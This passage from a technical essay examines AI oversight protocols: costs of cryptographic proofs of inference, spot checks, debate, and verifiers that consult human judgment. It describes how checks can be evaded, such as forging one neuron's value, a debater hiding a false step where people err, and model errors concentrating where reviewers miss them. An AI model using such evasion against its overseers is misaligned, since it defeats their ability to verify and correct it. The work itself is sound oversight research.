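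With the protocols known today, an overseer gains nothing useful by giving the prover superpolynomial time, though the space bound does not rule out a better protocol.

### What proofs cost for real models

Polynomial overheads differ enormously in practice. For a run that takes one second at a billion steps per second, a prover that does 72 times the work takes 72 seconds, while one that needs the square of the number of steps takes about 32 years.

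For neural networks, the most efficient complete proofs are arguments, so they rest on cryptographic assumptions. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that short one-message arguments usually have an overhead of a factor of 1,000 or more, because the prover performs computationally heavy cryptographic operations for every elementary step. On their machine, an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

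*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving speeds 20 to 60 times higher than earlier systems, and higher still when several machines share the work. It takes the finished text as given and proves that it is the right output, instead of proving the whole process of generating it token by token. Taking the text as given is also what makes a recorded chain of thought shallow.

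Anthropic built FlashProve because a user can't tell from a reply whether the advertised model wrote it, or whether a routing service substituted a cheaper one or an attacker altered the text (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The provider first commits to the model's weights and then proves that each reply came from them. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model, and covers about 16 million requests (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes.

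The startup Attestable has also published figures, but with less evidence to support them. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company calls them alpha results and hasn't named its proof system, and that as of August nobody outside the company could rerun the tests.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
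| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 53 | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 to 21 seconds |

The models, hardware and text lengths all differ, so the speeds can't be used to rank the systems. A more useful number for an overseer is the overhead of proving compared with running the same model. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times per graphics processor (GPU) on average and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Stated overheads may be unreliable. noze notes that *The Cost of Intelligence*, another 2026 paper, reports an overhead of about 1,000 times, although its own timings (0.6 seconds to prove a pass that takes 0.008 seconds) give a factor of 75.

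FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove the 1,024-token request, 72 times as long as the eighth of a second of one GPU's time needed to run it. Checking the proof takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. An overseer with the weights and the eight GPUs used in the comparison could rerun the request faster than they could check the proof, provided the rerun reproduced the original rounding exactly. The proof is useful to someone who has neither the weights nor the GPUs, such as a customer or a regulator, and because it is zero-knowledge, the provider doesn't have to reveal the weights.

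The team also proved in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, that the protocol is sound. People still have to confirm by hand that the Lean statements, the technical paper and the running code all describe the same protocol. The prover's code has no such proof, but soundness doesn't depend on that code.

### A cheaper check with a weaker guarantee

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the prover's work to almost nothing by giving up most of the soundness. Their protocol resembles the coin-tossing protocol that follows one random path through a circuit, but adds a hash tree to stop the prover from changing its answers.

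1. The provider runs the model, puts the output of every artificial neuron in a hash tree, and sends the root. The verifier already has a similar commitment to the model's weights.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer. The provider opens its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recomputes the neuron's value from these numbers. It then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, down to the input.

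For Llama-2-7B, committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds, about 67,000 times as long. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, partly because it has to include some of the model's weights.

The guarantee that Anchuri and colleagues can support is "other-model soundness", which means the verifier will notice if the provider ran a substantially different model and honestly reported that model's internal values. They tested the idea on two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths for each, the classifiers' internal values always differed measurably, even though both recognised dogs well. The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B also differed in every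 layer tested, least in the first block of layers and most in the last.

A provider that forges the record is harder to catch. It can change one neuron's value and compute everything after it correctly, so that only that neuron fails the check. In a layer of N neurons, a random path passes through it with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B's layers have at least 4,096 neurons, so one path catches the change with probability at most 1/4,096. Raising the chance to 99% would take nearly 19,000 paths, and their separate proofs would fill about 64 gigabytes, several times the size of the model.

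Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records by adjusting the input until the network gave a chosen output. In about 3.5 million path tests, the forged values never came close to the true ones. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the experiments measured distance from the true run, which the verifier doesn't have. The verifier checks only whether each value follows from the values before it, so a record with one false neuron passes nearly all of those checks, however far the later values drift from the true ones. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

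The protocol is useful against a provider that might cheat often. If each forged reply has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of being caught, a provider that forges every reply still has a 99% chance of being caught within about 19,000 replies, and a large enough penalty could deter it from starting. But a single false reply about an important decision would almost certainly go undetected.

### What the honest side's cost does to training

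In debate, how much work the honest debater must do also affects what the models learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted debates in which "it is easier to tell the truth than to lie", but their guarantee holds only if the honest debater can finish the required work.

Training gives each debater a limited amount of computing, and this can favour the liar. Suppose A claims that none of 200 studies found a certain side effect, when in fact one did. A can make the claim in one sentence, but B may have to read all 200 studies to refute it. At 10,000 tokens per study, that is two million tokens. If B can read only 100,000 tokens per debate, it gets through ten studies and finds the exception 5% of the time. A wins the other 95% of debates, so training rewards the false claim. A budget 20 times larger would let B read every study and win, but no realistic budget would be enough against obfuscated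 arguments.

Training against a sound single-prover verifier fails in a safer way. The model gets no reward for a true answer it lacks the compute to prove, but it gets none for a false answer either. The likely harm is that the model learns to favor claims that take little compute to prove, or to give up on hard questions.

Who does the extra work also matters. In a debate in ordinary language, the model itself has to find and write the honest argument, which uses up its own reasoning budget. FlashProve is separate software that works from the model's finished run, so the model doesn't have to learn anything new, and the developer supplies the computing for the proof. But producing and proving one answer takes as much computing as producing 73 answers without proofs. A developer with a fixed budget will be tempted to train on 73 unproven answers instead of one proven answer.

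Random audits are a possible compromise. If the developer proves a random 1% of the answers, chosen after the model has committed to all of them, the average overhead falls from 72 times the compute needed to run the model to 0.72 times. For lying to lose reward on average, the penalty for a caught lie has to be more than 99 times the reward for an undetected one. Such rare, large penalties make training noisier, and a model that lies only once in a million answers may never receive one.

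### Paying for proof when it matters

The full computation needed for a proof is easiest to justify for rare claims with serious consequences. If a company's model writes a million replies of similar length a day and a hundred of them inform decisions that the company can't reverse, proving those hundred adds less than 1% to its computing. At FlashProve's measured speed, one GPU could prove a million-token chain of thought in about two and a half hours, if that speed held for texts that long.

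The overseer doesn't always have to pick the important replies in advance. A provider that has committed to its weights and saved the prompts, replies and random choices could produce a proof later, on request. But the proof would show only that the model wrote the reply. If the decision depends on a data analysis program that the model ran, the overseer also needs a proof of that program's run, and producing it may take a quite different amount of computation.

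Debate is harder than proofs to reserve for occasional use. A sound verifier works whatever the prover learned in training, so a developer can start asking for proofs when they are first needed. A debate relies on a rival that has already learned to do the computationally heavy checking, and the rival can learn this only if the developer also runs long, computationally heavy debates during training.

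## What changes when the computation consults human judgment?

When a computation depends on human answers, no single prover can always convince a verifier of its result unless people answer a large share of the questions themselves. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* without any unproved assumption about memory, and the result holds even if the prover has little computing power. A debate can work with very few human answers because the rival points to the one in dispute. Without a rival, an overseer can still avoid most of the questions if a small share of false answers wouldn't change the output. This is often true of votes and averages, but not of a search for a single serious flaw.

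### A person as a black box

Theorists represent human judgment by an oracle because we can ask a person for a judgment, such as a lawyer's view of a clause, without being able to specify how they reach it. Guan and colleagues define the oracle as a fixed function, so its answer to a question can't depend on earlier questions. This is an idealisation, because real people get tired and remember what they have just read.

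The main single-prover proofs turn a computation into polynomials and evaluate them at random points of a finite field. This works for ordinary operations because the verifier knows their formulas. For example, "x AND y" becomes x × y, which equals 15 at x = 5 and y = 3, even though 5 and 3 aren't truth values.

An oracle has no known formula. Suppose every question is two bits long, and a person would say yes to 00 and 11 and no to 01 and 10. The polynomial (1 − x)(1 − y) + xy gives the same four answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. At x = 5 and y = 3 its value is 6 modulo 17, but the overseer can't ask the person for this value because there is no question (5, 3). The overseer could calculate it from the person's answers, but would need all four, because changing any one of them would change the result. With questions 100 bits long, the calculation would take about 10³⁰ human answers.

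A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem don't relativise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both become false for some oracles, so finding proofs that don't rely on polynomials wouldn't help. Debates with a polynomial-time verifier can settle every problem in PSPACE, and this theorem does relativise. Its proof needs no algebra because one debater's choices and the other's replies match the structure of these problems.

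Chen and colleagues cite a rule from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. The rule is a heuristic, and nobody has defined exactly which results it excludes. It applies when the verifier relies on something like a person, not when an ordinary program can do the checking. Someone may find a useful exception, since non-relativising methods are often more powerful. A result that relativises can still be useless, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of a model that makes intuitive judgments it can't explain.

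### One changed answer

Suppose a company wants to know whether any of a million emails shows that its staff took bribes, and a person has to judge each email. If all the emails are harmless, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of that. If one email does describe a bribe, a dishonest prover can pretend that people would call it harmless and send the verifier the same messages the honest prover would have sent in the first case. The verifier can discover the lie only by asking a person about that email, and if the email could be anywhere, a verifier that asks 1,000 questions has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it.

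Barbara and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about the random oracle model (the "ROM" of their title), in which the oracle's answers are random. For any number of steps t, there is a computation of about t steps that no single prover can prove to a verifier whose number of oracle queries grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier reads a very long proof, exchanges many messages and runs for longer than the original computation. A second theorem shows that when the prover also has to find a solution, its messages can't be much shorter than the longest possible solution, even if the verifier makes many queries.

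Cryptography doesn't help in general, because the dishonest prover can cheat without breaking any of it. It runs the honest prover's program with one oracle answer reversed, which takes almost no extra computing. A hash tree would commit the prover to its list of answers, but it can't show that each answer is what a person would say. Rewinding the prover doesn't expose the false answer either, because the prover repeats it every time.

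Even if every problem in P had a doubly efficient proof, that result would not cover computations that consult human judgment, because P contains only computations without an oracle.

Their theorem doesn't cover every kind of oracle. Cryptographers have built short arguments for a model that combines a random oracle with digital signatures. If experts signed each of their answers, a prover could collect the signatures and prove they were all valid, because checking signatures is an ordinary computation. This might help with judgments people have already made, such as signed inspection reports, but it wouldn't reduce the work of making new ones, because a person must still answer each question before signing the answer.

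### What the rival knows

In a debate about the emails, B names the one that describes a bribe, and the verifier asks a person about only that email. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that both of their basic protocols, halving and the transcript protocol with cross-examination, can work with O(1) queries to the human judgment oracle, so the number of queries doesn't grow with the computation. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because B can also query the oracle, and so behaves differently when one email is incriminating.

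The theorem assumes that the honest debater always predicts people's answers correctly, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that models may not be that accurate.

People also disagree with one another, so a more realistic oracle answers yes to each question with some probability. This gives A a new way to cheat. In a computation of T steps, A could misstate each probability by about 1/T. Each error would be too small to notice, but together they could change the result.

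Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the computation can be to human judgment. Suppose the probability that the human judgment is yes changes by at most δ for every question. A computation is K-Lipschitz if its probability of answering yes then changes by less than K × δ. If the output is just the answer to one question, K is about 1. If it is yes only when ten separate answers are all yes, K can be about 10. If it is the majority opinion of 101 people, each equally likely to say yes or no, K is about 8. In general, K can be as large as a constant multiple of T.

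Their protocol for this setting, Theorem 6.2 in the paper, generates the transcript one bit at a time:

1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the relevant earlier bits.
2. A and B each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two and drop any whole part, so the result is random if either of them chose at random.
3. If the result is no greater than A's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
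4. B can stop at any bit and dispute A's probability. If a person's answer determines that bit, the verifier puts the question to many people, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to its figure. If B never stops, the last bit is the output.

The verifier makes O(K²) oracle queries because its probability estimates must be accurate to within a small multiple of 1/K, and doubling the accuracy of an estimate takes four times as many samples. For a fixed K, the number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the computation, T. The verifier saves work only if K is much smaller than √T, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps.

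The number of human answers can be enormous even when it is fixed. With K = 1, the published protocol polls for about 20 million answers and rejects A's probability if it differs from the poll result by 1/600 or more. In the review of research on caffeine and learning, A's estimate of 75% would have to be right to within about 0.17 percentage points. The proof uses generous constants, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different ones. But a poll of an evenly divided population needs about 90,000 answers to bring its typical error down to 1/600. If a dispute depends on how many people would agree, rather than on a clear yes or no, settling it exactly could take more human work than most projects can manage.

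### Spot checks without a rival

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. They consider this a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean very much.

With a robust computation, a prover can't get a false output by lying about one answer. It has to misreport more than a fraction ε of them, and random checks soon find one. Their simplest protocol is an argument, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power:

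1. The prover runs the whole computation, predicting the human answers. It puts all the questions and answers in a hash tree and sends the root.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that, with these answers, the computation asks exactly these questions and gives the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover opens them. The verifier puts those questions to people and rejects if any answer differs from the recorded one.

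The second step can use polynomials because it treats the recorded answers as ordinary data. Only the third step involves people.

Suppose a computation makes a million oracle calls, ε = 0.01, and the verifier checks 200 entries. If the claimed output is false, more than 10,000 of the recorded answers must be false, and the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With about 2,060 checks, the chance falls to one in a billion. If each question takes a person ten minutes, 200 checks take 33 hours, 2,060 take about 340 hours, and answering all million questions would take more than 80 working years.

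The check can also reject honest provers, because a single mismatch is enough to fail. A model that predicts people's answers correctly 99% of the time would fail a 200-question check 87% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it could get only about one in 1,900 predictions wrong. The verifier can allow more mismatches if the computation's output doesn't depend on every answer being right. Suppose the output stays correct when up to 5% of the answers are false, and the honest model gets 1% wrong. A verifier that allows up to five mismatches in 200 would reject the honest model less than 2% of the time and accept a false output about 6% of the time. Repeating the check would reduce both figures.

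Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. The first is for computations whose questions don't depend on earlier answers, such as a fixed list of passages to review. The prover uses a proof of proximity to show that its list of questions and answers leads to the claimed output, which leaves the verifier with a few entries to check. People answer the questions in those entries, and the GKR protocol shows that the computation generates those questions. If the output is false, the true list is far from every list that would lead to that output, so the proof of proximity very probably fails.

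One answer often determines the next question. A reviewer might first ask whether a study is relevant, and ask about its methods only if it is. Chen and colleagues sort such questions into d levels, each depending only on earlier levels. At the start, the prover sends a checksum for every level, which stops it from adjusting its earlier answers to suit later questions. The two parties then work backwards through the levels, using one proof of proximity per level. The number of human answers grows roughly in proportion to d/ε. At ε = 0.01, 10,000 levels would need about a million human answers, so the protocol would save nothing on a computation that asks a million questions.

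The protocol of Guan and colleagues, which rewinds the prover, avoids this growth. The prover fixes an encoding that includes the oracle's answers, and the verifier checks a random sample of those answers. At ε = 0.01, the verifier needs 180 human answers to keep the chance of missing every false answer to at most one in six, regardless of the number of levels.

### One query to a polynomial

The fourth protocol by Chen and colleagues replaces the robustness requirement with the assumption that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate anywhere in the field. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the list of questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. The prover then shows, again with Kilian's protocol, that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u and asks the prover for G(u)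 and F(u). It then queries the oracle once, at G(u), and checks that the answer is F(u).

One query is enough because a single false answer makes F a different polynomial from the true one, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. With a million questions of 100 bits each and one variable per bit, F has degree at most about 10⁸. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of missing a false answer is at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because, in the email example, one incriminating email changes a single answer of an ordinary oracle but changes a low-degree polynomial almost everywhere.

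The protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. It relies on collision-resistant hashing and on the hardness of a lattice problem called SIS.

A person can't take the oracle's place here, because G(u) is almost never a real question that someone could answer. Any set of human answers can be represented by a polynomial with one variable per bit of the question, but evaluating it at a random point requires the answers to every possible question. The paper's formal definition is even more restrictive, because it encodes each question as a single element of the field. A nonconstant polynomial of degree 1,000 takes any one value at most 1,000 times, so its values can be limited to yes and no on 10³⁰ different questions only if every answer is the same. The single-element encoding looks like an oversight, since the introduction describes the version with many variables.

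The version with many variables suits a fixed database much better. A trusted computer can read the database once and calculate the value at G(u), with no human involved. Chen and colleagues hope to extend the method to oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

In the table, ℓ is the number of oracle calls, D is the depth of the computation, and n is the input length. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is 2^−σ.

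| Protocol of Chen and colleagues | Sound against | Human or other oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | O(σ/ε) | Õ(σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(D) |
| Robust, questions in d levels | Any prover | Õ(σd/ε) | Õ(σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(dD) |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Provers with limited computing power | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + n) | O(1) |
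| Low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Õ(n) | Õ(1) |

In the first two rows, a larger ε means fewer questions for people, but it gives the verifier's computer more work by increasing the term εℓD. A computation that tolerates 30% false answers also tolerates 1%, so an overseer can choose the balance. With a million calls and a depth of 100, εℓD is 3 × 10⁷ at ε = 0.3 and 10⁶ at ε = 0.01.

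### Which judgments are robust?

A vote is robust if the result isn't close. If 60% of a million answers are yes, a prover would have to change a tenth of all the answers to overturn the majority, so 20 checks are enough for the hash-based protocol. If 50.5% are yes, ε is 0.005 and the verifier needs 400 checks. With a margin of a few votes, checking would take more questions than the vote itself.

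The overseer usually doesn't know the margin in advance. Chen and colleagues require the computation to be robust on every possible input, while Guan and colleagues require this only for the input in question. A majority vote fails the stricter requirement because some inputs lead to near-ties. For a simple vote, the overseer can make the margin part of the claim by accepting only if at least 51% of the recorded answers are yes. If spot checks then show that at most 1% of the recorded answers are false, the true share of yes answers is at least 50%. But a simple vote doesn't need a prover, and when a program processes the answers further, it is much harder to tell how many can be false without changing the output.

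Guan and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives little evidence about real tasks. The classifier they used as the oracle was right about only 59.4% of random six-pixel views, yet the typical majority vote could tolerate about 30% false answers. The 30% figure comes from 50 images selected partly for robustness, and they say it doesn't show what to expect from other images or more complex computations. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

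A single decisive question is enough to break robustness, just as one unstable step can defeat a true argument in prover-estimator debate. The definition by Chen and colleagues accounts for how far a false answer can spread by recalculating every later question that depends on a changed answer.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. This can work for a few decisive questions. At ε = 0.01, protecting one of them in a computation with a million other questions would take about 20,400 copies, so that reversing their majority requires more than 1% of all answers to be false. The prover would answer nearly all of these copies, and about four of the 200 spot checks would fall on them. But the copies of each decisive question take up about 2% of the list, so at most 50 such questions can be protected.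 An overseer who knew which 50 questions were decisive could put them to people directly.

Redundancy doesn't help with the emails, because any one of the million could be the incriminating one. Asking about each email 101 times makes the list 101 times longer, but a dishonest prover still has to lie about only one email. Only about one in two million answers has to be false, so the verifier would have to check about four million entries. Redundancy doesn't help with a contract in which any clause could be ruinous, either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

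Robustness is therefore more plausible for questions about how common something is than for questions about whether it occurs at all. An overseer could confirm by spot checks that a model's answers are usually polite, or that most studies support a conclusion. But confirming that a codebase contains no deliberate backdoor, or that no step of a plan is catastrophic, requires either a rival who can find any flaw or a person who reads everything.

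### When the people are wrong

All these protocols establish what people would say, which isn't always the truth. The risk of a wrong verdict is greatest in a debate, where the verdict may depend on one human answer. If people misjudge 1% of questions and A knows which ones, A can place its false step at one of them. B can point to the step, but the person will side with A. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem whether debate can still work when the human oracle is wrong about some questions.

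The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests an approach that assumes people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The debater who disputes a claim chooses a rule that rejects human answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, and may replace any rejected answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, a claim wins only if some argument for it survives that many errors, so debate also needs robust arguments when people can be wrong.

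The fraction depends on which questions count. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that all fall in the other 1%. A reader of the post objected that the questions that bear on any one claim may be such a small share of all questions that the opponent could replace every relevant answer. The reader also asked how to measure ε without known correct answers for comparison. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for some questions. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until it begins to prevent useful work and then lower it slightly, although the resulting value would be practical without being known to be safe.

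There is reason to doubt that human errors will be rare and scattered. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can make their errors systematic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that models with shared weights and training data may make more correlated mistakes than people do. Random spot checks will find false reports of human opinion wherever a prover hides them, but a check will pass if the person doing it makes the same mistake as the model, because their answers will match.
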